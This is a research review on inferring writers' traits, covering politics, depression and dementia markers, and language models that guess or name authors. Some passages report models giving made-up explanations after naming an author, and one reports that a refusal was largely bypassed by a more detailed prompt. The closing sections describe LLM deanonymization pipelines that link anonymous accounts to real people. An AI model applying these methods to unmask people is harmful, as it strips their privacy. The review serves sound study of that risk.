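Political ideology is often obvious from the content of people's writing. Someone who calls for lower taxes and tighter borders is probably on the right, whatever their style. To find out whether style adds any information, researchers must remove political statements and account for the tastes and ways of life that go with political views.

*On the Grammar of Politics* (Cichocka et al., 2016) suggests that conservatives prefer nouns because nouns make the world seem more stable and certain. For example, "Anna is an optimist" describes a type of person, while "Anna is optimistic" could describe a mood. In a Polish study, socially conservative participants had a stronger preference for nouns over verbs and adjectives, and their need for structure accounted for the link. In Arabic, social conservatives preferred sentences made up only of nouns. More conservative US presidents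 also used a larger share of nouns in major speeches.

The first two studies are better evidence about style, because preferences between grammatical forms depend less on topic. Speeches are harder to interpret. A speech about institutions and treaties needs many nouns, speechwriters draft much of the text, and fewer than 50 presidents have served, in very different periods. A preference found in an experiment may also be too weak to show in someone's emails.

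Studies of social media have used far more people, but with less control over what they write about. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, point out that earlier systems had succeeded only in telling publicly declared liberals from declared conservatives. People who announce their politics probably also write about it more. They instead surveyed 3,938 Twitter users, who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. The groups differed in political engagement as well as ideology, and this affected how often they used political keywords. A classifier can therefore identify strong partisans by how much they write about politics. Leaving out moderates also makes the task easier.

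*Top Gear or Black Mirror* (Kurnaz and Hale, 2022) inferred Twitter users' political leaning after removing their political tweets. The study took up to 3,200 recent tweets from each user and used results that people had shared from voting advice websites as labels. The classifier could also use the accounts each person followed. It reached F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.85, depending on what share of users it had to classify. The results did not depend on how politically active users were.

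This is good evidence that non-political posts reveal political leaning, but not that style does. The title names two British television programmes, one about cars and one about the dangers of technology, and a taste for either could help the classifier. Tweets about fishing and country music give similar clues. To isolate style, researchers would need to mask these subjects too, or compare people on the left and right who write about the same programme.

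The bloggers' personality test included a scale for liberalism, so types of words can be compared by their correlation with it. More liberal bloggers used fewer words for family and home (both −0.25) and religion (−0.16), fewer pronouns (−0.21), and more prepositions (0.16). Among single words, "prayers" (−0.36) and "hubby" (−0.34) correlated negatively with liberalism, while "particularly" (0.37) and "entirely" (0.33) correlated positively. The last two look like matters of style. But if conservative bloggers wrote more about their families and liberal ones more about books and society, that difference in genre alone could explain much of the difference in pronouns and adverbs.

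Researchers have also studied whether liberals use more complex language than conservatives. The usual measure is integrative complexity, which human coders score by how far a text recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. This concerns reasoning as much as style, since a writer can present both sides in short sentences. *Are Conservatives Really Simple-Minded?* (Conway et al., 2016) compared statements on many topics by students and by candidates in the 2004 US presidential election, and found that ideology made little or no difference overall. Liberals' statements were more complex on some topics and conservatives' on others, so a study could find either group more complex depending on the topics it covered.

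Measures based on word and sentence length are closer to style. In *Liberals Lecture, Conservatives Communicate*, Schoonvelde and colleagues (2019) applied one such measure to 381,609 speeches, mostly by European politicians. Speakers from culturally liberal parties used more complex language than those from culturally conservative ones, but the economic left and right did not differ consistently. Politicians adapt their speeches to the voters they want to reach, so the difference may reflect their audiences more than their own habits.

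## Inferring depression, distress and cognitive decline

Personality and political views usually change slowly, but depression often comes in episodes, and a text can reveal an episode only if the person wrote it around that time. Some studies define depression by a questionnaire about the past week or two, others by an interview, a diagnosis in medical records or membership of an online forum. Dementia, by contrast, usually gets worse over years, and pathologists can check for Alzheimer's disease after death.

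### First-person pronouns and self-focus

The best-studied sign of depression in writing is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". The usual explanation is the self-focus hypothesis, which Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Smartphone language and resting‐state EEG indicators of self‐focused attention*. Under this hypothesis, people who think about themselves tend to compare themselves with a standard, such as the student they hoped to be. If they fall short, they try to close the gap, and those who cannot may get stuck thinking about themselves and become depressed. They would then have more reason to write "I".

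Experiments support parts of this account. People used more first-person singular pronouns when researchers put a mirror in front of them. Writing an essay in the first person increased self-focus, and avoiding "I" while reflecting on feelings weakened negative emotional reactions. The last two results suggest that using certain pronouns can affect a person's psychology, at least briefly, although Chung and Pennebaker found no such effect in their own studies.

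In 2004 Rude, Gortner and Pennebaker studied students' essays about starting college. Depressed students used "I" more than students who had never been depressed. Students who had recovered from depression did not use it more overall, but they used it more as their essays went on.

Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people. The overall correlation was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.16. Journals prefer positive findings, but the published correlations were not noticeably stronger than the many unpublished ones they included. Gender made no clear difference. The link therefore seems real, but guessing from people's pronoun use whether they have above-median depression would be right only about 54% of the time.

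### Depression or general distress?

Depressed people also tend to feel anxious, angry and upset, so frequent use of "I" might be a sign of negative emotion in general. Tackman and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, a preregistered analysis of data on 4,754 people, collected by six labs in the United States and Germany. Depression correlated with the use of first-person singular pronouns at 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13). The link appeared for "I" and "me" but not for "my", and in every kind of language sample except impersonal ones.

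Negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel bad that is close to neuroticism, showed a similar pattern. Controlling for it substantially reduced the link between depression and pronoun use, but controlling for depression did not substantially reduce the link between negative emotionality and pronoun use.

A partial correlation shows how this can happen. The research synthesis *Notes from the Underground* gives correlations with first-person singular pronouns of 0.10 for depression and 0.15 for neuroticism. Suppose that depression and neuroticism correlate with each other at 0.6. The correlation between depression ($D$) and pronouns ($I$) among people with the same level of neuroticism ($N$) is then

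$$r_{DI\cdot N}=\frac{r_{DI}-r_{DN}\,r_{NI}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DN}^2)(1-r_{NI}^2)}}=\frac{0.10-0.6\times0.15}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.15^2)}}\approx0.01$$

The same calculation with depression held constant leaves a correlation of 0.11 for neuroticism. The value of 0.6 is an assumption, but any strong overlap between depression and neuroticism would have a similar effect. So frequent use of "I" is better read as a weak sign that someone is prone to distress than as a sign of depression in particular.

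Use of "I" may still help distinguish depression from anxiety. In *Language of Depression and Anxiety* (2023), Stade and colleagues analysed clinical interviews with people who had varying levels of both, and found that depressed people used "I" more. This doesn't contradict the multi-lab result, because anxiety is only one part of negative emotionality.

Another possibility is that depressed people have more troubles to talk about. DeLap, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Self-Focus, Depression, and Life Stress in Adolescents*, analysed recordings of 241 adolescents describing stressful events in their lives. Those who used "I" more had been through more stress and reported more depressive symptoms, though interviewers did not rate them as more depressed. The links lost significance in most of the robustness tests, some of which controlled for stress.

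### The effect of the subject

Tuck, Zhu and Thompson randomly assigned 457 students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience while listening to matching music (*Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, August 2026). The correlation between depressive symptoms and use of "I" was 0.15 in the sad stories and −0.05 in the happy ones. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.037), so it needs replication.

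The assignment had a larger effect. First-person singular pronouns made up 10.5% of the words in sad stories and 8.3% in happy ones, a difference of almost 0.6 standard deviations. Within the sad stories, a student one standard deviation higher in depressive symptoms used "I" only about 0.15 standard deviations more. A profiler that compared one person's sad story with another's happy story would therefore mostly detect the difference in topic.

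Other recent results are mixed. *Fabla* (2025), a diary study of 73 people, found a correlation of 0.31 between depression and first-person pronoun use in spoken entries, but no significant correlation in typed ones. The spoken result was no longer significant after correction for the 36 relations tested. *M.I.N.I.-KID interviews with adolescents* (2024) found that healthy adolescents used first-person singular pronouns more than depressed ones did in German interviews.

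The link between first-person singular words and depression may also depend on the language. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents* (2026) found no such link in Turkish. Turkish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun because the verb ending already shows who is acting, as in "gittim" ("I went"). When they include the pronoun, it may be for emphasis or contrast.

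To study future depression, Li and colleagues recorded what 126 adolescents typed on their phones for up to a year, an average of about 100,000 words each. Sixty-six had recovered from depression, and 60 had never had a psychiatric disorder. Those whose pronouns were more often first-person singular had a higher risk of a later depressive episode (a hazard ratio of 2.02, where 1 would mean no difference).

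This is stronger evidence than a correlation at one point in time, but 28 of the 29 adolescents who had an episode had been depressed before. The analysis controlled for sex and current symptoms but apparently not for past depression. Heavy use of "I" may therefore have been only a sign of past depression, and no help in predicting a new episode once that history is known.

Li and colleagues also measured alpha waves, a brain rhythm that earlier research connects with self-focus. Adolescents with stronger alpha waves used "I" more, as expected, but had a lower risk of depression. They suggest that alpha waves also reflect a form of mental control that protects against depression. That may be true, but it makes the brain measurements weak support for the self-focus hypothesis.

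### Absolutist words

Therapists have long thought that anxious and depressed people tend to think in absolutes. *In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) tested this with a list of 19 words such as "always", "totally" and "entire". It counted these words in posts by over 6,400 members of 63 internet forums, correcting for common phrases like "not completely" and "hello everyone".

| Forum group | Absolutist words |
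|---|---|
| General topics, asthma, diabetes and cancer | 0.97% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 1.13% |
| Schizophrenia | 1.14% |
| Eating disorders | 1.25% |
| Recovery from depression or suicidal thoughts | 1.31% |
| Anxiety | 1.45% |
| Depression | 1.45% |
| Borderline personality disorder | 1.47% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.80% |

Topic is unlikely to explain all of this. Forums on subjects as different as cancer and student life had similar rates of absolutist words, and people in the recovery forums used many of these words even though their posts were very positive. The differences between the anxiety, depression, suicidal and general groups remained after the researchers controlled for pronouns and negative emotion words.

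Absolutist words nevertheless convey partly what a writer is saying, not only how. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone treat them as function words that belong to style, but "I always fail" makes a different claim from "I often fail". Counting these words partly measures what people believe about their lives, which is also why therapists are interested in the count.

The published effect sizes are easy to mistake for differences between individual writers. The depression forums average 1.45% and the control forums 0.97%, while individual writers vary with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The $d$ between writers is therefore only about 0.5, which would let a reader sort them with about 60% accuracy. The paper reports a $d$ of 3.14, which would imply about 94% accuracy if it applied to individual writers. That value matches a common conversion from the test statistic, $2t/\sqrt{df}$, with about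 29 degrees of freedom, so it seems to reflect the number of forums and not the number of people.

In a 300-word post, the difference is about three absolutist words versus just over four. The labels are also uncertain, because someone who posts in a depression forum may not have a diagnosis, and members of other forums may be depressed.

### Predicting a diagnosis from Facebook posts

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) avoided some of these problems by using diagnoses. Patients at an emergency department in a US city agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. The researchers compared 114 patients who had a recorded diagnosis of depression with 569 who did not. They used only posts from before the first diagnosis, or before the same date for the comparison patients.

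Their model used words, two-word phrases and 200 automatically extracted topics, and reached an AUC of 0.69, so it gave a patient with a diagnosis a higher score than one without 69% of the time. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, this corresponds to a $d$ of 0.70, because

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A balanced threshold would then correctly classify about 64% of each group. One in six patients in the study had a diagnosis, so only about a quarter of those flagged would have one. Accuracy was somewhat better (0.72) with posts from the six months before diagnosis, among patients who had written enough, and fell to 0.62 with posts from three to nine months before.

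The researchers found that the model did about as well as screening questionnaires. However, the questionnaire results came from a separate study of 1,551 elderly people, and both studies treated diagnosis codes as the truth. Doctors often miss depression, and a code may record only what a patient said about a past illness. A questionnaire that correctly detected depression in an undiagnosed patient would count as wrong. The comparison shows that posts and questionnaires agree about equally well with medical records, but not that they measure depression equally well.

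Much of the model's success probably came from content. Patients with a diagnosis used more first-person singular pronouns (a standardised coefficient of 0.19), but they also wrote more about hospitals, pain and surgery (0.20) and about tears and crying (0.15). The topics alone gave an AUC of 0.65, while posting times gave only 0.54. Doctors have more chances to record a diagnosis for people who often go to hospital, so the hospital topic may partly reflect how the study obtained its labels.

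Age and gender can also account for much of a model's apparent success. In *Head versus heart*, a study of loneliness and depression, predictions from Facebook language correlated with depression scores at 0.31. Predictions from age and gender alone correlated at 0.25, and combining language, age and gender raised the correlation to only 0.32.

Such models may also fail for whole groups. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared 868 Black and White Facebook users matched by age and gender. Use of "I" rose with depression among White users but not among Black users. The predictions of a model trained on White users' posts correlated with depression scores at 0.39 for other White users and 0.13 for Black users. When the model was trained on Black users' posts instead, the correlation for other Black users was still 0.13.

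De Freitas (2024) replies in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* that people may hide depression in public posts, especially if they face prejudice, and express it in private. The emergency-department study complicates both positions, because it also used Facebook posts and found the usual link with "I" even though about 70% of its patients were Black. The link could have come mainly from the patients who were not Black, or a recorded diagnosis may differ from a questionnaire score in some relevant way.

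No marker or model in these studies is suitable for diagnosing depression in an individual. A model could at most help decide whom to invite for a proper assessment, with their consent, and it would first need testing in each group it was meant for.

### Idea density and the Nun Study

For dementia, the best-known measure is idea density, also called propositional density. It is the number of propositions (simple statements) per ten words. Verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions usually each add one. Take the ten-word sentence "The old farmer slowly repaired the broken gate before winter." It contains five propositions:

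1. The farmer repaired the gate.
2. The farmer was old.
3. The repair was slow.
4. The gate was broken.
5. The repair came before winter.

Its idea density is 5. "The farmer had a gate, and he mended it" has three propositions in nine words (he had a gate, he mended it, and the link between the two), so its density is about 3.3. Researchers can measure idea density in text on any subject, though it depends partly on meaning, since adding "old" adds a claim.

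The Nun Study followed Catholic sisters in the United States into old age. Snowdon and colleagues (1996) measured idea density in autobiographies that nearly 100 of the sisters had written at an average age of about 22. Low idea density strongly predicted poor cognitive function about six decades later. Autopsies of 14 sisters confirmed Alzheimer's disease in all of those with low idea density and none of those with high idea density.

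Fourteen is a very small sample, but later research in the wider study supported the link, according to *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer’s disease from spontaneous speech in German* (2026). The wider study eventually included 678 nuns and about 600 autopsies. The sisters had similar housing, work and medical care, which makes differences in adult life a less likely explanation but also makes the sisters unlike most people.

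One common interpretation is cognitive reserve, the idea that a capable brain can tolerate more damage before symptoms appear. Reserve could explain why some sisters stayed mentally sharp, but not why their brains had less of the disease. Another possibility is that early brain development affects both writing and later vulnerability.

The disease might also have begun to affect writing decades before any symptoms. Evidence in the review *Propositional density* counts somewhat against this. In a study of people at risk of inherited Alzheimer's disease, those with the mutation that causes it did not write less densely, although those with APOE ε4, a common gene variant that raises the risk, did. Idea density at 22 cannot show that someone is declining, since they may always have written that way. Detecting decline requires texts by the same person from different times.

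### Novelists and a diarist

Novelists leave such texts over many years. Garrard and colleagues (2005) compared Iris Murdoch's first novel, one from the middle of her career and her last, *Jackson's Dilemma*, which appeared about two years before doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease. The last novel had a narrower vocabulary and more common words than the earlier two, but its grammar was similar.

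Le and colleagues (2011) extended the comparison to 51 novels by Murdoch, Agatha Christie and P. D. James. Vocabulary shrank and repetition increased in late novels by Murdoch and Christie, while James, who aged without dementia, served as the healthy comparison. But Christie was never formally diagnosed, so it would be circular to infer dementia from her novels and then count her as a success for the method. Murdoch is therefore the only confirmed case among the three. *Cognitive Writing Process Characteristics in Alzheimer's Disease* mentions similar findings for the Belgian novelist Hugo Claus, but that is still very few people.

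Editing could distort the results in either direction. An editor who removed repetition would hide a decline, while an editor who stopped correcting a famous author could create the appearance of a decline. Genre and plot also affect word choice. In Christie's late novel *Elephants Can Remember*, elderly characters try to recall an old crime, so some vague and repetitive language suits the story.

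Diaries usually have no editor. In *A Diary-Based Study of Language Use During Cognitive Decline*, Pabst and Tagliamonte (2020) studied one person's entries from age 60 to 91. The diarist often left out the subject of a sentence, as in "Made cranberry muffins", but did so much less as cognition declined. Pabst and Tagliamonte think this learned diary style disappears before more basic ways of writing.

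When diarists leave out the subject of a sentence, it is usually "I", so a diarist who stops doing this will write "I" more often. A program that treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression could mistake this effect of cognitive decline for low mood. The evidence comes from only one diarist, so it doesn't show how common the change is.

### Rhythm in finished text and in typing

Finished text preserves some rhythm, such as how much sentence length varies and where the writer put punctuation. Sentence length by itself is a poor sign of illness, because healthy people also tend to use shorter and simpler sentences as they age. Sentence length also depends on the questions people answer. In the German interviews, depressed adolescents averaged nine words per sentence and healthy ones six, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed "yes" and "no" answers.

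Pauses and typing speed are another kind of rhythm, and only a keystroke record preserves them. Suppose two people type "The farmer repaired the gate." One types it without stopping, while the other pauses for four seconds before the last word, types "door", deletes it and types "gate". Their finished sentences are identical, although the second person may have had trouble retrieving the word.

A record of typing speed and pauses could help to detect cognitive problems, but slow typing can also come from arthritis, an unfamiliar keyboard or an interruption. Comparing people with their own earlier typing would control for some of these causes. Novels, letters and ordinary web pages do not record typing speed or pauses, so researchers cannot make this comparison with them, and a language model trained on finished text cannot learn from the pauses.

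## Testing what a language model infers about a writer

The profilers described so far learned from labelled examples. A language model in pretraining has few such labels, so if it learns to infer traits, the most likely reason is that this helps it predict the next word.

### Why prediction should teach author inference

Suppose that writers come in several types, each with its own habits. The best prediction of the next word is then a weighted average of what each type would write:

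$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=\sum_{\text{type}}p(\text{type}\mid\text{text})\;p(\text{next}\mid\text{type},\text{text})$$

The weights, $p(\text{type}\mid\text{text})$, are an inference about the author. Suppose British writers would continue the text "We took the lift up to my" with "flat" 50% of the time, and American writers 1% of the time. If 20% of writers are British and the rest are American, a model that ignores the word "lift" gives "flat" a probability of about 11%. A model that uses "lift" as evidence and raises the weight on British writers to 95% gives it about 48%.

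The formula describes the best predictions, whatever method produces them. A model could also learn that "flat" often follows "lift" without representing the writer's nationality.

Each new word changes the weights. For two types, A and B, the log odds add up as they did for Hamilton and Madison:

$$\log\frac{p(A\mid\text{text})}{p(B\mid\text{text})}=\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}+\sum_{t}\log\frac{p(w_t\mid A)}{p(w_t\mid B)}$$

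Suppose that "the" makes up 6.0% of the words of type A and 5.5% of the words of type B, and that nothing else differs. Each "the" adds $\ln(6.0/5.5)=0.087$ in favour of A, and each other word subtracts 0.0053. If the writer is of type A, the average gain per word is

$$0.06\times0.087-0.94\times0.0053\approx0.00023$$

The unit is the nat, the natural-log counterpart of the bit. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to $\ln 20\approx3.0$ nats, so a model starting from even odds needs about 12,800 words to reach them. Even then, about one type-A text in nine would look more like type B by chance. With fifty independent features, each as informative as "the", the model would need about 260 words.

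That last figure is much too optimistic because it assumes that the fifty features are independent. If they correlated at 0.3 with one another, they would provide only about as much evidence as three independent features, and the model would need about 4,000 words. Both calculations also assume that "the" makes up exactly 6.0% of the words written by everybody of type A. If individuals within each type varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the frequency of "the" would provide only 0.125 nats of evidence on average, or odds of about 1.13 to 1, even in a text of unlimited length.

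Jacob Andreas made a broader version of the argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). People choose their words to suit their beliefs and goals, which training text often leaves unstated. A model that predicts such text well may therefore learn to estimate the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and to predict what someone with them would write next. On Andreas's account, the training text comes from many people who contradict one another, and the model represents whichever of them the context suggests, so it needs no consistent beliefs of its own. He adds that models make these estimates only sometimes, and that the estimates are approximate and partial.

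One objection is that most of the gain in prediction may come from topic. If types A and B are equally common, knowing a writer's type improves the prediction of "the" by only about 0.00006 nats per word. If a text is about ice hockey, and this makes "puck" a thousand times more likely than usual, recognizing the topic improves the prediction of a single "puck" by 6.9 nats. Knowing the writer's type would improve the prediction of "the" by that much only over about 120,000 words. Training therefore rewards a model far more for recognizing the topic than for inferring the writer's type.

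Small gains can still add up over a very large training set, and next-word prediction teaches some style. The small models that Stropkay and colleagues trained could often recognise their own author even after markers had replaced all the content words. But each model was trained on only one author, so it never had to infer who was writing.

### What a good test needs

Some users of language models use the word "truesight" for a model's apparent ability to infer things about a writer that the text doesn't state. Most of the evidence for it has been anecdotal. The blog post *Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, to measure it. The post reports no results, and its author says that none of the work has been done, but the design is a useful template.

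TruesightBench would recruit people whose texts have never been in any training data, because a model that recognises a well-known blogger can recall the blogger's age instead of inferring it. Each person would answer the same prompts in several genres. A separate set of public authors would show how much recognition helps.

The organisers would then remove stated facts, such as "As a German engineer", and mask names and places.

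How the researchers ask also matters, because a model may refuse to answer even when it could make a good guess. Researchers can make the model choose from a fixed list, or read off the probability it gives to each answer. For example, if it gives "German" 30%, "French" 10% and the rest to refusals, then German has 75% of the probability given to real answers. Researchers should also change the order of the options, in case the model tends to favour the first.

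Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, show how large this effect can be. They asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 which Reddit user had written each of 500 comments. The model named the right user for 181 comments when it was sent a detailed prompt directly. When it was sent a short question through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it named the right user for 22 and refused 443 times.

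TruesightBench would compare models with a stylometric baseline, a simple classifier that uses function words, punctuation and sentence lengths. The baseline gives a rough idea of how much the texts' style reveals about their writers. A model that beats it may be better at inferring traits from style, or may be using content that the classifier doesn't use. The altered copies of each text help to distinguish these explanations.

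| Change to the text | What it removes | If accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names and places | The most obvious facts | Other content or style is enough |
| Standardise capitals and punctuation | Punctuation habits and traces of software | The words are enough |
| Shuffle the sentences | The order of ideas and of sentence lengths | Sentence order adds little |
| Paraphrase | Much of the original wording | The model probably relies on content |
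| Use another genre by the same author | The conventions of the first genre | The cue is not tied to one genre |

*Truesight* suggests that a model has the interesting ability if it does well on all the altered copies. This is right for copies with masked names but doubtful for paraphrased copies, where steady accuracy is a sign that the model is relying on content rather than style.

Finally, the test should check calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. The Brier score combines calibration and accuracy:

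$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\left(p_{ik}-y_{ik}\right)^2$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives to option $k$ for text $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. With two options, putting 80% on the right one gives a score of 0.08 and putting 80% on the wrong one gives 1.28, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

### Early tests of attribute inference

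In the best-known early study, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight attributes of each user, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 98% for sex, 86% for location, 78% for age and 63% for income. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

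These figures measure agreement with human readers. The researchers labelled the comments by reading them, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and used only labels they were fairly sure of. The test therefore included only attributes that a person could work out, often from content. In one example modelled on the real comments, a commuter complains, "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 recognised the hook turn as a traffic manoeuvre used in Melbourne, which is impressive, but the clue is a fact about the road rather than a feature of the commuter's writing style.

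Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed places, organisations, dates, ages and other details. Accuracy in inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. Overall accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the attributes people had found easiest to spot, but by only 8 for the hardest. Some of the surviving clues were regional phrases, which are closer to style, but others were facts the anonymiser had missed. The study did not include a test of style alone.

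A follow-up, *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), used GPT-4 in a system called AutoProfiler and grouped the system's guesses by stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 85% in the least confident group to 100% in the two most confident. Human judges again decided which guesses were right.

A 2024 experiment had better labels, since it used OKCupid dating profiles whose owners had stated their own details. Researchers gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each profile. The model was 86% accurate for gender and beat a baseline of population averages for education and ethnicity. It did no better than the baseline for sexuality or for age (30 and under or over 30). The sample may partly explain the result for age, since users of a dating site are mostly young adults and some may lie about being over 30.

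Dating profiles also contain many hints, such as a remark about looking good in a suit. The researchers therefore tried student essays on set topics, published too recently for GPT-3.5 to have been trained on them. Accuracy for gender was still 80%. This is better evidence that the model infers gender from style, though boys and girls may choose different examples for the same essay. Without a stylometric baseline, it isn't clear whether the model detected anything that a count of pronouns would miss.

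### Naming an author from a short passage

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing whether language models could name a writer, rather than only infer attributes. Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy, and it named Piper as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, who also have large online followings. Piper had turned off Claude's memory, and got the same answer from it on a friend's computer and through a direct connection to the model.

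A column on politics and television narrows the list of possible authors, so Piper tried other genres. Opus 4.7 also identified Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel (after about 500 words) and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. The essay was about competitive debating, which Piper admits may have been a clue.

Other people soon tried the same thing, with less uniform results.

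- The writer of *Claude knows who you are*, who claims to be one of the internet's most minor personalities, used a new description of a wrestling move. Opus 4.7 reliably gave the right name, although the writer had hardly ever mentioned the sport online. The prompt's introduction alone was not enough.
- According to FlowingData, the columnist Megan McArdle got a correct answer from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, and an even faster one from a eulogy.
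- Tom Chivers repeated the test with part of a book from 2019, as Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports. This is much weaker evidence, because the model may have read the book.
- Another prolific blogger found that Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini all recognised three short unpublished texts, but none recognised four college application drafts from 2003.

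Opus 4.7 failed to identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. When given messages from a private chat group, it wrongly named other members, who were friends of the real writer. Piper attributes this to friends picking up one another's habits of style. If so, the model had placed the writer in the right group without identifying the individual, which is close to inferring a type.

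A reader of the article suggested a simpler explanation. Piper has long been known for asking chatbots to guess authors, so the question itself might make a chatbot more likely to name Piper or someone in Piper's circle. Another reader got wrong names at first, and found that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own chatbot settings. After the reader deleted the list, the chatbot named Piper every time.

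The reasons models gave didn't help separate style from content. For the film review, Claude claimed that effective altruists, a community Piper is associated with, are famously fond of the film. Piper doubted this and thought that models make up such explanations after naming an author. A model can therefore name the right author and still give a wrong explanation.

### Finding people through what they say

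The largest study of identification by search, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), relies mainly on content. It tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. A language model summarised each user's posts as a list of stated and inferred facts, and the researchers removed names, web links and other direct identifiers. A second model then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

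In a second experiment, the researchers replaced open web search with a fixed set of candidates. Their system summarised each person's text, searched for similar summaries, and had a model compare the best matches. When tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, the system linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An older method, designed for structured data such as film ratings, linked 0.1%. Search alone linked 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the comparison step.

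The summaries could mention writing style, but a summary omits most of the original function words and punctuation. The security writer Bruce Schneier's post *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the models infer where people live, what they do and what interests them, then search for them. A careful human detective could do the same more slowly. The users in the main test had not hidden their identities, so people who do would probably be harder to find.

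### Results from newer models

Desai and colleagues ran a much larger version of Piper's test in the autumn of 2026. They gave each model one text at a time and asked for the author's name, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The largest set of texts was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them.

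Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments that were at least 200 words long and newer than the training data.

Fable 5.2's confidence was also informative. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so it understated its accuracy. DeepSeek was overconfident on the public texts, where its confidence averaged 43% and its accuracy was 5%.

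Content clearly helps a model identify a writer. In a set of published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own papers and 17% of the rest. Its explanation for one correct answer used both content and style. The reviewer had written "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher" and had taken a specialist's position on whether economic growth makes people happier. According to the explanation, this left only a few candidates, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax ruled out most of them. As Piper found, such an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

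To measure how much topic contributes, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about 34 recent papers on language technology. It correctly named an author 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. For journal reviews, it identified the reviewer 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28% from the review itself. A paper's topic is therefore far from enough to identify its reviewer. But a full review contains the reviewer's opinions and expertise as well as their style, so style does not explain all of the 26-point difference.

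In a more direct test, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 to identify the author again. The private reviews in this test came from six volunteers, four of them members of the research team.

| Texts | Right name, original | Right name, rewritten | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 16% | 38% |
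| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 62% |
| Published journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 71% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 81% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% | 90% |

Opus 5.5 needed little of the original wording for papers, presumably because the rewrites kept the methods and citations. Its accuracy on private reviews fell by more than half when they were rewritten, which suggests that wording mattered a great deal there. The drop is only a rough guide to the role of style, since rewriting can also blur the content. The 55% result for the ICML reviews wasn't checked against rewritten versions, because the study's ethics approval didn't cover further experiments on them.

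Success also depends heavily on how familiar the model already is with the writer. Desai and colleagues asked the models to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3, without showing them any text. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it recognised 69% of comments by users with over 500 recent posts in the same forum, and 2% of those by users with none. More reasoning helped most with accounts that were slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, where accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest.

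A model can also use what it knows about a writer to imitate them. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that user's style, then tried to identify the user from them. It named the right user from at least one comment for 45% of the users it both knew well and had recognised from real comments, and for none of those it neither knew nor recognised. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so human readers might find them less convincing.

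A model could know a prolific writer's habits without being able to infer a stranger's traits. For example, it could learn that one reviewer writes "indeed" and works on happiness without learning anything about how style relates to first language or temperament in general. Lee's test avoided this problem by using writers no model could have known, but it included only three.

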